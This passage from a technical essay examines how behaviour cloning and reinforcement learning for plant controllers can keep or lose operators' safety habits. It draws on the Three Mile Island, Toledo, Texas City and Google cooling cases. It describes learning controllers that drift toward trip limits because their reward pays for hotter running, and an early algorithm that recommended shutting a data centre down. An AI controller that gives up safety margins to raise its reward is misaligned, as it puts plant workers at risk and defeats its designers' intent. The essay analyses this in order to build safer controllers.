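On 28 March 1979 a relief valve on the pressuriser at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve's power was off, but operators took it to mean that the valve had shut. Water escaped, the pressure fell, and emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The low pressure also let water boil elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the water level there rose even though the plant was losing water.

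The *Report of the President's Commission* (1979) on the accident at Three Mile Island found that a relief valve stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators feared the plant was "going solid", meaning that the cooling system was filling completely with water, and cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

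These operators knew their rules well. BTW Media reports that they had scored above the national average in their licensing exams, but their training had not prepared them for these conditions. It also describes a similar event at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressuriser rose, and operators again interrupted the emergency flow. They later stopped the leak by closing a second valve, and the core was not damaged.

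A log of normal running at such a plant would show operators keeping the level within its band. A cloned policy would copy this easily and pass any test in normal conditions. But it would do the wrong thing in a leak, as would a controller with a fixed penalty for a high level.

The inventory for the invented reactor has the same weakness. The reactor's operators never change the coolant valve by more than 2% in five minutes. Suppose a pump fails when the valve is 40% open, and the temperature will reach 200 °C in five minutes. A controller that kept to the 2% limit would take 150 minutes to open the valve fully. The limit should therefore apply only outside upsets, and the inventory should include a separate measure of how quickly operators open the valve during them. If the logs contain too few upsets to measure this, engineers will have to work it out from the process itself.

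### Toledo: carrying on through an upset

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists alarm floods and the management of abnormal situations among the main safety issues.

The trouble had begun nearly 15 hours earlier. Reuters (2023) reported that a relief valve on a line carrying naphtha, a light and very flammable liquid, opened at 3:20 a.m. and again at 8 a.m. Another valve upstream also opened, and its vibration caused a leak of 63,625 pounds, which an emergency team isolated. According to Chemical Processing, workers then stabilised the refinery by shutting down and bypassing several units. Later a worker found a leaking seal on a crude oil pump and shut the pump down, and another pump sped up to maintain the flow.

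CSB's *Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Refinery* (2023) reports that at about 6:09 p.m. liquid naphtha began to fill a drum that normally held only vapour. The naphtha overflowed and ran through gas pipes into boilers and furnaces. Naphtha then escaped from a pressurised vessel, and the resulting cloud caught fire. Insurance Journal (2024) puts the release at over 23,000 pounds.

Each of the workers' actions looks like a reasonable response to the fault they were dealing with at the time. A policy cloned from that day's log would learn to isolate the fault, bypass it and carry on. The log contains no example of a rarer response, which is to stop the whole operation because too many things have gone wrong at once.

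Stopping a plant also carries risk, because the plant eventually has to be started again. Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before BP, analysed 15 years of data and found that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal operation. A controller that shuts down at every small fault could therefore make the plant more dangerous. Engineers need to define which combination of faults justifies stopping, rather than reward every shutdown.

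More than 3,700 alarms went off in the 12 hours before the accident, or about five a minute. Chemistry World reports that the CSB found they overwhelmed operators and delayed their response to critical alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre's guidance says an operator needs ten minutes on average to deal with one alarm. About 50 more would arrive in that time, though presumably spread over several consoles.

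A controller that responds to an upset by calling a person gives that person one more alarm to handle, even if the controller itself can process 3,700 alarms without tiring. A call made during an alarm flood may go unanswered for much longer than one made when there are few alarms. The inventory's measure for calling the supervisor should therefore count only calls that leave the supervisor enough time to respond, given the alarm rate when the call is made. The refinery now collects suitable data. CSB notes that it tracks every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

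### Which habits to protect

An inventory of operator behaviours should list overfilling the tower as a habit to remove before training, but it should also record why the operators did it, because the furnace will still need protection. Taum Sauk's two feet of freeboard was worth preserving, measured from the real top of the wall. The pressuriser rule is also worth keeping, provided it doesn't apply when there are signs of a leak.

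A safety behaviour counts as surviving if the controller matches the operators. But if the recorded operators waited too long to shut down, a controller can match them and still be unsafe. Engineers should then judge survival against the operators' figure and set a separate, stricter target for acceptance. With a single target, they couldn't tell whether training had weakened the original behaviour.

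### Drift towards the boundary

In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed an explanation for how unsafe habits build up. He pictured an organisation moving within a space bounded by financial failure, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push away from financial failure and workers push away from overwork, so the organisation tends to move towards accidents. Rasmussen wrote in the caption to his diagram, reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), that under strong pressures behaviour "will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance".

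This fits Texas City well. The CSB found that BP had set targets of 25% budget cuts in 1999 and 2005, and that the central training staff had fallen from 28 to eight. Supervisors had also postponed repairing the tower's level gauge because the maintenance schedule left too little time. Taum Sauk fits less neatly. Changing the probes' logic spared people false trips, which is consistent with the pressure to reduce effort, but the freeboard shrank because of a new gauge. Three Mile Island hardly fits, because its operators were trying to avoid a danger they knew about.

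A controller trained to maximise reward can drift in a similar way. At Texas City, each uneventful start-up made a full tower seem more normal. If reward rises with the reactor's temperature, each uneventful hour at 190 °C likewise makes the controller more likely to move to 191 °C. In both cases the benefit is immediate, but the safe limit isn't apparent until something goes wrong.

The comparison with human operators has limits. A controller doesn't get tired or annoyed by false alarms, so it has no pressure to save effort unless the reward penalises valve movements. It also can't change the rules around it, as people did at Taum Sauk and Texas City. If it can only move the coolant and feed valves, it can't change the 200 °C trip setting. And it can go through a thousand pump failures in a simulator, which no crew could do on a real plant, but only if the simulator includes them.

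The controller's drift is harder to catch than human operators' drift because it can happen much faster. The records at Texas City cover 19 start-ups over five years, so managers had plenty of time to notice a pattern. A controller might complete 19 simulated start-ups in a few minutes and change its behaviour before anyone looks.

The two kinds of drift can also add up, because a cloned policy starts with the margins operators were keeping when the log was recorded. If the reactor's operators had drifted from 185 °C to 188 °C over ten years, last year's log would show only a steady 188 °C. Reinforcement learning would then start with 3 °C of margin already lost. Engineers can look for this by plotting each margin over as many years as the records cover and checking what else changed when the margin did.

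### The accidents that never happened

Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of Rasmussen's paper, adds his point that people never follow rules to the letter, so an investigator who compares an accident with the rulebook will nearly always find a violation. The investigator learns little from this about how dangerous the violation was, because it may be just as common on days when nothing goes wrong.

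The Texas City figures illustrate this *selection bias*, the error that comes from studying only cases with a particular outcome. Operators filled the tower beyond the gauge's range in 15 of the 19 start-ups. If the explosion had been equally likely in any of the 19, there would still have been a 79% chance that it happened in one of those 15. The count alone is therefore almost no evidence against overfilling. The main evidence is that operators can't control the level once it rises beyond the gauge's range, because they can't see it.

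The procedure allowed the temperature to rise by 50 °F an hour, and on the day of the explosion it rose by 73 °F an hour. According to CSB's records, it rose by more than 100 °F an hour in most of the 19 earlier start-ups. Heating helped to push the liquid over the top, but the heating rate did not distinguish that day from the earlier start-ups.

Selection bias can also make a good response look useless. The invented reactor's operators cut the feed in 36 of their 40 upsets. Suppose the reactor tripped in two of those 36 and in three of the other four. An investigator who studies only the five trips will see that operators cut the feed in two of them (40%) and may conclude that cutting it doesn't help much. Across all 40 upsets, the reactor tripped about 6% of the time after a feed cut and 75% of the time without one.

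There seems to be no general count of accidents that operators have averted, and the examples often come from investigations of later failures. At Taum Sauk, FERC records that workers saw water going over the wall on 25 September 2005, when the remnants of a hurricane raised waves on a nearly full reservoir. The plant immediately began generating to lower the water. The dam held that day, but the response depended on somebody being there to see the wall. In December the reservoir overflowed at about five in the morning, while the plant was under remote control. At Toledo, the emergency team isolated a leak almost three times the size of the later release.

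Hendron and colleagues describe Cabin Creek, a Colorado dam built at about the same time as Taum Sauk, which also had no spillway on its upper reservoir. The pumps overfilled this reservoir too, even though its highest operating level was nine feet below the top of the wall. The dam survived, and the panel gave much of the credit to its cleaner, well-compacted rock and gentler slope. Someone who studied only failed dams would miss Cabin Creek and might conclude that nine feet of freeboard is enough to prevent overfilling.

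Engineers with a plant's full log can avoid much of this bias by searching for the condition rather than the outcome. For the invented reactor, they would find every upset, including unreported ones that ended quietly, and record what the operators did and how close the temperature came to 200 °C. The quiet upsets are the best available evidence of which responses work, but they can still mislead if operators chose different responses for easy and difficult upsets.

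## Cloning the operators: what the copy keeps and misses

Almost every row in the operator log records normal operation, so a cloned policy has few examples of what operators do in an upset. Some safety behaviours disappear during cloning, before reinforcement learning starts. Engineers who don't test the clone at that point may later blame reinforcement learning for these losses.

### The loss and the training steps

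Written out for a network with weights θ, the cloning loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

where N is the number of rows, and sᵢ and aᵢ are the state and the operator's action in row i. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the procedure in four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a model, choose a loss and minimise it. On the invented reactor, engineers would pair each minute's readings with the valve moves that followed, and hold back some whole weeks for testing. (Random rows would make a poor test, because neighbouring minutes are nearly identical.) The training program takes a batch of rows, computes the loss, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats until the loss on the held-back weeks stops falling.

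Engineers also have to choose a form for the distribution π, commonly a normal distribution with a predicted move μ(s) as its mean and a fixed standard deviation σ. The loss for one row is then (a − μ(s))²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so training minimises the squared error, and the best prediction for a state is the average of the operators' moves in that state.

A clone that models control moves with a normal distribution can break a prohibition even if the operators never did. The reactor's operators never raised the feed when the temperature was above 194 °C, so the clone might correctly predict a feed change of zero there. But a normal distribution centred on zero puts half its probability on increases, so a controller that samples its moves would raise the feed slightly about every other minute. Giving the network a separate "no change" option avoids this.

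### Ten shutdowns in half a million rows

A year of one-minute records has 525,600 rows. If the operators shut the reactor down early ten times that year, and each shutdown takes up twelve rows, the shutdowns make up 120 rows, or 0.023% of the loss.

Suppose the clone gives the logged action a probability of 1% in the shutdown rows when it should give 90%. The loss in each row is then 4.6 instead of 0.1, which raises the average over the whole year by about 0.001. Raising the probability of every ordinary action by a tenth of one percent would offset that increase. With squared error, the shutdowns affect the loss even less. If the feed valve runs from 0 to 1, missing every shutdown completely adds as much to the loss as an ordinary scatter of 1.5% in the valve's position.

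A large network can learn the shutdowns despite their rarity. It can fit their 120 rows if the states look different from the rest, because no rows with similar states show a different action. But the twelve minutes of each shutdown are so alike that the network has only about ten examples to generalise from. If engineers hold back a fifth of the data, they can expect two shutdowns to test on. A clone that handles both correctly could still have a true failure rate as high as 78%, by the usual 95% upper confidence bound.

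### Errors that add up

The loss measures how well the clone matches the operators only in states the operators reached. Once the clone runs the plant, a small error can move the plant into a state that operators rarely visited, where the clone's next error is likely to be larger.

Ross and Bagnell bounded the reward a clone can lose in 2010, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates the bound. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the clone gets that action wrong with probability ε, and each step is worth at most 1, then the clone's total reward over H steps falls short of the expert's by at most about min(H, εH²). For an eight-hour shift with one decision a minute, H is 480. With ε at 0.1%, the clone makes 0.48 errors per shift on average. If an error spoils every step after it, and 240 steps remain on average, the expected loss is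 about 115 steps. (The bound is twice that because it omits a factor of a half.) Doubling the length of the run quadruples the loss. If the clone could recover from each error in five minutes, it would lose only 2.4 steps on average.

Later work shows that the H² is partly avoidable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss given above. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, they proved that the shortfall grows only in proportion to H, provided one network covers all the steps and can represent the expert. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the clone relatively worse. Plant operators don't fit these conditions well, because they differ from one another and act on information that the network never receives. For experts who vary, H² can still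 be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

Valve positions are continuous, which makes the worst-case error much larger. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic clone can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems that settle down by themselves after a disturbance. For systems that don't settle down, such as a reactor close to runaway, they proved that no method that learns only from the expert's records can always avoid this exponential growth. The proofs use deliberately difficult cases, so they don't contradict the walking robot result.

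Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that simple cloning works if the expert's data are spread widely enough. Operators who keep a reactor within 3 °C of 188 °C don't provide much spread, and the more consistently they do so, the fewer examples their log contains of recovering from 197 °C.

Another remedy is to have the clone choose several moves at once and carry them out without checking the state in between. This reduced the error in their simulations. On the reactor, however, a block of eight one-minute moves would take eight minutes, and an upset can reach the trip in five.

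The closest test on an industrial process used a simulated nuclear reactor, with a predictive controller as the expert instead of a person. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, trained four clones on about 80,000 data points from 260 simulated runs of 48 hours. The clones had to keep the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core within 5 percentage points of a reference. The expert never broke this limit in 1,000 new runs. The clones broke it in 2.2% to 7.8% of runs, even though their actions differed from the expert's by less than 1% on average. The clone that matched the expert most closely broke the limit in 4.7% of runs, while a slightly less accurate one broke it in only 2.2%. In the failure the paper illustrates, power demand was rising and then suddenly reversed at about the 15th hour.

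Most of the violations were small, which suggests that a wider margin would have absorbed many of them. A clone of cautious operators starts with such a margin, but its own errors use up some of it. Engineers should therefore calculate the handling margin from the clone's behaviour on a simulator rather than from its loss on held-back data. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows that this loss can rank clones in the wrong order, because the control loop that carries out a clone's commands can amplify its errors, and some loop settings amplify them much more than others.

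### Copying the last move

Suppose the reactor's operators move the coolant valve once every 20 minutes on average. A clone that receives the valve's last position can match 95% of the rows by leaving the valve there, whatever the temperature. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the *copycat problem*, in which the clone predicts the next action from the previous one instead of from its cause. In a well-known driving example, a clone that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

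Copying hides the loss of rare responses especially well. In a twelve-row shutdown, only the first row contains the decision, and the other eleven repeat it. A clone that never starts a shutdown can therefore match 110 of the year's 120 shutdown rows. The ten rows where a shutdown starts are only 0.0019% of the log, so engineers should score them separately.

Other inputs can mislead a clone in the same way. If operators usually silence an alarm just before they cut the feed, the clone may learn to cut the feed when someone silences an alarm. Once the clone is in control, there may be nobody silencing alarms, so it may fail to cut the feed when needed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) calls this error *causal misidentification*.

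*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a partial remedy for driving clones, which is to hide the car's past positions in half the training examples. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each version of the problem has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one version works on another.

### Waiting and watching

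Removing the history would stop the copying, but it would also keep the clone from reliably waiting after a move, as the operators do. Suppose that at 191 °C the operators open the coolant valve by 2%, then wait five minutes for the temperature to respond. If the temperature stays at 191 °C throughout, one in six rows at this temperature contains a move. A clone that doesn't know when the valve last moved can only learn this average rate. If it samples its actions, it has a 60% chance of moving the valve again within the next five minutes, and two such moves add up to 4%, twice the operators' limit.

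A clone that minimises squared error instead opens the valve by the average amount, 0.33%, every minute. It moves the valve by at most about 1.7% in five minutes, so it passes the inventory's test for small moves, but it never waits to measure the effect of a move.

A decision to wait is also hard to learn because it can look the same as inattention in a log, as with Bainbridge's furnace operators. The clone can copy the operator leaving the valve alone, but not the operator's readiness to move it. Engineers can help the clone learn part of the decision by giving it the time since the last move and the temperature trend, and then checking separately that it isn't just repeating its last action.

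Adding history to a controller's inputs can also expose it to situations its training data doesn't cover. HOFLON, for example, used running totals of past error as inputs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) point out that these totals stayed constant during much of each logged start-up because the old controllers had reached their limits. Under the new controller, the totals kept growing and reached values that the log never contained so early in a run.

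### What the operators knew

Suppose four of the reactor's ten shutdowns began with something the log doesn't record: a phone call, a leak found on a field round, or an odd noise from the pump. The readings were normal each time, so those rows look the same as roughly 500,000 others in which operators kept the reactor running. The best possible clone trained on this log gives a shutdown a probability of 4 in 500,000 in every normal minute. If the clone samples its actions, it shuts the reactor down at random about four times a year, whether or not the pump is failing. If it always takes the most likely action, it never shuts the reactor down in these conditions.

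The version that shuts down at random would pass a test that only counted shutdowns. Engineers would need to check whether shutdowns follow the noise, which requires a record of the noise.

If the log doesn't record what prompted an operator's action, neither more rows nor a better learning method can recover it. Mowbray, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Using process data to generate an optimal control policy*, argue that operators can't quantify the manual changes they make, but that inverse reinforcement learning can recover them from historical data by working out a reward that would explain the logged actions. That may well work for a preference such as staying near 188 °C, which affects thousands of rows, but it can't connect a shutdown to a phone call that wasn't recorded.

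Engineers can turn some of the operators' hidden reasons into inputs by recording more before training begins. They could add a microphone on the pump, time-stamped notes from field rounds and a button that operators press when someone calls. If a shutdown in the old log still has no explanation, engineers can leave its rows out of the cloning data and assign that response to a person.

### Choosing what to copy

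The choice of data affects each class of safety behaviour differently. The entries in this table are inferences from the arithmetic and experiments in this section, because nobody seems to have measured these effects on a plant.

| Choice | Actions never taken | Margin | Small moves and waiting | Rare responses | Cross-checking | Help and override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use every shift and operator | Helps: more chances on record | Averages cautious and bold crews | Blurs different habits | Helps: more events | Helps: more disagreements | Helps: more takeovers |
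| Drop whole runs that contain deviations | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts |
| Give upsets more weight | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Helps | Helps if faulty readings also get more weight | Helps if the log records calls |
| Copy only the best operator | Hurts: fewer chances | Depends on what "best" means | Helps if that operator is steady | Hurts: fewer events | Depends on the operator | Hurts: fewer takeovers |
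| Add a "call for help" action | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Partly replaces them | Helps when instruments disagree | Helps with calls, not override |

Including more operators means including worse ones. Bougie and colleagues tested the effect of imperfect examples in a simulated vinyl acetate plant. They rewarded a learning controller for matching either the actions of the existing PID loops or only the plant states those loops produced. With examples of steady running alone, average scores were 0.82 for matching actions and 0.91 for matching states. Adding 15 examples in which the loops handled disturbances poorly reduced the score for matching actions to 0.65, while the score for matching states barely changed, at 0.90. Matching states could preserve the margin operators keep even when their valve work is poor. It wouldn't necessarily preserve small moves, because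 different moves can lead to the same temperature.

Removing deviations can leave very little data. At Texas City, dropping the start-ups in which the level rose past the gauge would leave four of the 19 and remove every example of operators bringing the level back down. Engineers would do better to cut only the rows in which operators overfilled the tower and keep those that show the recovery. Durkin and colleagues kept runs that came close to being unsafe because they expected the wider range of conditions to make the controller safer.

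Weighting the training rows needs similar care. To raise the 120 shutdown rows to 5% of the loss, engineers would have to count each one about 230 times. The clone would then shut down in about 19% of minutes in a state where operators did so once in 1,000 minutes. The four shutdowns with hidden causes would become roughly 920 a year. It's safer to give extra weight to every row from an upset, whether or not operators responded, because that leaves the proportion of rows with a response unchanged in each state.

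Cloning with squared error averages the operators' actions, which works for some behaviours and fails for others. If one crew holds 186 °C and another 190 °C, a clone that holds 188 °C is reasonable. But if half the operators respond to an upset by stopping the feed, and the other half leave the feed alone and open the coolant valve fully, the clone halves the feed and opens the valve partway, which no operator has tried. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) lists difficulty with several distinct ways of acting among cloning's known weaknesses. More flexible distributions can represent both responses, but the controller then has to stick to one of them for the whole upset.

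Copying only the best operator avoids mixing different operators' behaviour but leaves fewer examples to learn from. With five equally busy operators, each would have handled about eight of the year's 40 upsets. Plants are also likely to rank operators by output, and the top-ranked operator may just be the one who runs closest to 200 °C.

None of these choices gives the clone a way to signal that conditions have moved outside its training. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies clones that use a stopping rule to hand over when the system no longer behaves as it did in training. The clone's own probabilities are a poor trigger for such a rule, because a network can give a wrong action high probability when conditions are far from its training data. Even a rule that misfires in only one minute out of 1,000 would call the supervisor about 525 times a year, compared with the 27 calls in the operators'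 inventory. To accept override, the clone needs a different input that shows when a colleague has taken control of the valve. Without it, the clone may learn the colleague's moves as part of its own job.

Engineers can also ask the operators for help during training. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a method called DAgger, in which the clone runs, an expert gives the correct action for each state it reached, and the clone trains again with those answers added. This supplies examples of recovery that the log lacks. Beja-Battais and colleagues could do this easily because their expert was a program, but their clones still broke the limit. Operators would have to choose actions for hundreds of simulated states without the sounds and phone calls they normally rely on.

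### HOFLON's charge on fast moves

Instead of copying actions, HOFLON uses the log to estimate which actions lead to good results. Durkin and colleagues train a *critic* on it, a model that predicts the value Q of an action. They also train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each logged state and action into four numbers and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs unfamiliar combinations badly, so its error φ serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. At every step, a numerical search picks the action a that maximises

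Q(s, a) − λ₁φ(s, a) − λ₂‖a − a_prev‖²

The last term is a charge on fast moves, which grows with the square of the change from the previous action a_prev.

In one test, the controller had to start up the simulated polymerisation reactor by raising the polymer concentration from zero to 100 kg/m³ while holding the temperature near its target, making a control move every 30 minutes. In the other, it had to change the grade on a simulated paper machine, raising the paper's weight from 64 to 102 g/m² and its ash content from 7% to 17% while holding moisture at 9%. HOFLON earned its higher reward on the paper machine while tracking the paper's weight slightly less accurately.

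The last step of the comparison method, implicit Q-learning, is a form of cloning that gives more weight to actions with better estimated results. On the reactor, its policy accounted for about 90% of the variation in actions held back from training, but it tracked both targets less accurately than the controllers it had learned from and received less reward.

Chan and colleagues later repeated the reactor test with 15 runs. HOFLON's median total reward was 13,393, compared with 12,327 for the best logged run, and none of its start-ups failed. Without the unfamiliarity penalty, four of the 15 failed. Even with the penalty, 35% of the steps in the first 20 hours were outside the range of the logged data.

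The penalty on fast moves had almost no effect. Durkin and colleagues give λ₂ as 0.04, but Chan and colleagues found 0.0042 in the published code. At that value, changing the coolant temperature by 6 K reduces the reward by about 0.00001 units, while the critic's predictions for different actions in one typical state varied by 247 units. HOFLON's coolant moves were still tiny once the reactor had settled, with a median of 0.02 K per step. Chan and colleagues attribute the small moves to the critic, which uses decision trees and predicts a constant value beyond its data, so searching further out does not raise the predicted value. When they replaced this critic with one type of smooth critic and a weak penalty on uncertainty, the median move rose to 4.3 K, with the same penalty on fast moves.

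Slow moves therefore survived in HOFLON because of the type of critic, and an engineer who replaced the critic could lose them without changing the charge. A larger λ₂ would protect them better but would affect other safety behaviours. On the invented reactor, with both valves scaled from 0 to 1, the charge for cutting the feed completely would be 2,500 times the charge for a 2% coolant move, which would discourage the response an upset needs. The charge also wouldn't train the controller to wait, because ten 1% moves add up to a tenth of the charge for one 10% move. Engineers could suspend the charge during upsets and set a separate minimum time between ordinary moves.

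## What the reward does to safety margins

A safety margin costs money every hour and saves money only when something goes wrong. That cost isn't part of the cloning objective, but it lowers the reward at every step once reinforcement learning begins, so the controller tends to give up any part of the margin that earns no reward. Process engineers were trading margin for profit long before reinforcement learning, and their calculation is a good guide to how a reward will change the margin.

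### Cutting variation, then moving the mean

Engineers quantify the reasoning in Boder's cruise-control comparison to decide whether a better controller is worth buying. They estimate how much it will reduce the variation, then how far the mean can move toward the limit without readings crossing it more often than they do now. Bauer and Craig (2008) review such estimates in *Economic assessment of advanced process control*. Most of the financial gain usually comes from moving the mean.

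If the limit is L, the standard deviation is σ and the engineers want k standard deviations of margin, the new mean is

μ = L − kσ

The invented reactor's operators keep the mean temperature four standard deviations below 200 °C, which is 188 °C when σ is 3 °C. A controller that cuts σ to 1 °C can run at 196 °C by the same rule. If profit rises by $10 an hour for each degree, the extra 8 °C is worth about $700,000 a year.

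In both cases about three readings in 100,000 would be above the limit, so on that measure the plant is as safe as before. But suppose a batch of unusually reactive feed raises the temperature by 6 °C, too fast for any controller to respond, and the logs contain no such event. A reactor at 188 °C would reach 194 °C and keep running, but one at 196 °C would reach 202 °C and trip. The standard deviation reflects only the disturbances in the logs, so the rule counts the operators' whole 12 °C as handling margin, although they kept 8 °C of it for a pump failure.

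A learning controller can end up in the same place without anyone doing the calculation. Suppose its reward is $10 an hour for each degree, less $50,000 for each trip. If every minute's reading is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the average reward per minute is, apart from a constant,

mμ − C·P(T > 200)

where m is the profit per degree per minute (about 17 cents), C is the cost of a trip and T is the temperature. This is highest when φ(z) = mσ/C, where z is the margin in standard deviations and φ is the normal density. With σ at 3 °C the best mean is 186.2 °C, and with σ at 1 °C it is 195.2 °C. A controller that becomes steadier therefore earns more by giving up 9 °C of margin, even though its reward includes a penalty for tripping. Making the penalty ten times larger only moves the best mean back to 194.7 °C, because ordinary variation almost never carries the temperature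 from there to the limit.

### Cliff walking

On-policy learning seems to produce some safety margin even without a reward term for keeping one. The standard illustration is the cliff-walking example in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. A program crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The program loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, while the route along the top row takes 17. During training, the program makes a random move 10% of the time.

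Q-learning learns the route along the edge, and SARSA learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid. A random move can go in any of four directions, so the program has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each of the ten squares beside the cliff, or about a 22% chance of falling somewhere along the edge. SARSA's values include those falls, as they did the reactor's trips from 198 °C, but Q-learning's leave them out. Q-learning's route would be the best if the program never moved at random, but it does during training, so Q-learning scores worse than SARSA.

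SARSA learns a route away from the edge only if the program makes random moves often enough. With a small probability ε of a random move, the expected number of falls along the edge is about 10 × ε/4, or 2.5ε. Each fall loses about 106 points, counting the wasted moves. Walking one row further up takes two extra moves, which lose 2 points, so the detour is worthwhile only if 2.5ε × 106 is more than 2. This means ε must be above about 0.75%, or one random move in 130. Below that, the edge route is best for SARSA as well. Sutton and Barto note that if ε gradually falls to zero, both methods end up with the edge route.

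An on-policy margin of this kind is a handling margin for the controller's own randomness. As exploration falls, the controller's actions vary less and the best path moves towards the limit, as in the engineers' calculation. PPO can do the same, because its policy usually includes a standard deviation that training can reduce. On the reactor, the margin would then be widest early in training and narrowest at the end, so a test halfway through would overstate the final margin.

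Engineers could keep the exploration noise constant throughout training and switch it off when the controller goes live. This leaves some spare margin, but its size depends on how much noise they chose, so it would match the 8 °C needed for a pump failure only by luck.

Randomness in the plant has a more lasting effect. If gusts of wind sometimes pushed the walker sideways, SARSA and Q-learning would both learn to stay back from the edge, even with no exploration, because the next state in both updates would reflect the wind. A disturbance that happens often enough in training can produce a permanent margin under either method, but a pump failure is probably too rare to do so.

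### A failure once in thirty years

Suppose the reactor's coolant pump fails once in 30 years on average, and that a failure at 196 °C would take the temperature to 204 °C and cause serious damage. Running at 196 °C instead of 190 °C earns an extra $1 a minute, or about $15.8 million over 30 years. Even with the exact failure rate, a controller would run at 196 °C unless the damage cost more than that. The owners can deal with that part of the problem by putting a high enough price on the damage.

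The controller also has to learn that the failure exists. In a year of training on the plant, there is a 97% chance that the pump never fails, in which case all 525,600 minutes of data favour running hotter. The controller would need about 90 years of training to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A simulator is faster, but it may not be fast enough if its pumps fail at the true rate. *Gnu-RL* (Chen, Cai and Bergés, 2020) cites a building controller that needed 5 million steps, or 47.5 simulated years, to match an ordinary feedback controller. A run of that length has a one-in-five chance of containing no pump failure.

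Even when a failure occurs, a huge penalty may help less than the designer expects. Many versions of PPO rescale the results in each batch of data to a standard deviation of one. In a batch of 2,048 steps, a single step with an enormous loss ends up about 45 standard deviations from the mean, whether the loss was $5 million or $50 million. PPO also limits how far each batch can change the policy, then discards the batch.

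The designer can instead spread the cost of the failure over ordinary minutes. If the damage would cost $50 million and the pump fails once in 15.8 million minutes on average, the expected cost is $3.17 for each minute in which a failure would cause that damage. A pump failure adds 8 °C, so the reward should deduct $3.17 for every minute spent above 192 °C. With σ at 1 °C, the earlier calculation then gives a best mean of 190 °C, the figure required by the inventory of safety behaviours. The controller can learn this from a few hours of data because the data doesn't need to include a pump failure.

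Engineers can also make the simulated pump fail 1,000 times as often, or about once every 11 days, and divide the cost of the damage by 1,000. The expected cost per minute stays the same, but a run of 47.5 years now contains about 1,600 failures. The controller therefore also gets practice in responding to a failure, whereas with the charge it learns only where to run before one happens. Both methods require someone to have identified the hazard and estimated its rate. If nobody can agree on a price, engineers can instead limit the expected amount of violation.

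### Google's cooling systems

If a reward contains nothing except energy savings, the best policy is to switch everything off. CIO Dive reports that when Google first applied machine learning to its data centres, the algorithms recommended that engineers "shut down the entire facility" to save energy. Google's engineers adjusted the system, and *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reports the saving. At that stage, operators checked the software's recommendations and carried them out.

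*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced this arrangement and controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions, then picks the one that should use the least energy while satisfying constraints written by the operators. The local control system checks the choice against its own constraints before carrying it out. Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later.

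The engineers chose to confine the system to a narrow operating range, even though this meant smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. They therefore set the safety margin themselves and could reduce it later, whether or not the learning algorithm changed.

The system surprised its operators in winter by producing colder water than usual, which lowered the energy needed for cooling. This doesn't seem to have reduced the margin against overheating, since colder water moves the servers further from their temperature limit.

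*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source rules out predictive control. It does count a later project. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe that project's algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centres.

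Luo and colleagues tested their controller on the water-chilling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. For three months at each site, it alternated daily with a rule-based controller from Trane, a building-systems company. It used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. The team had tuned Trane's rules before the test, so the saving over a typical plant might be larger.

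The reward was the negative of the energy used. The team expressed safety and comfort requirements as 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. They had considered penalties for violations, but found it very hard to get people to say how large each should be. The controller met the measurement constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to that of Trane's rules.

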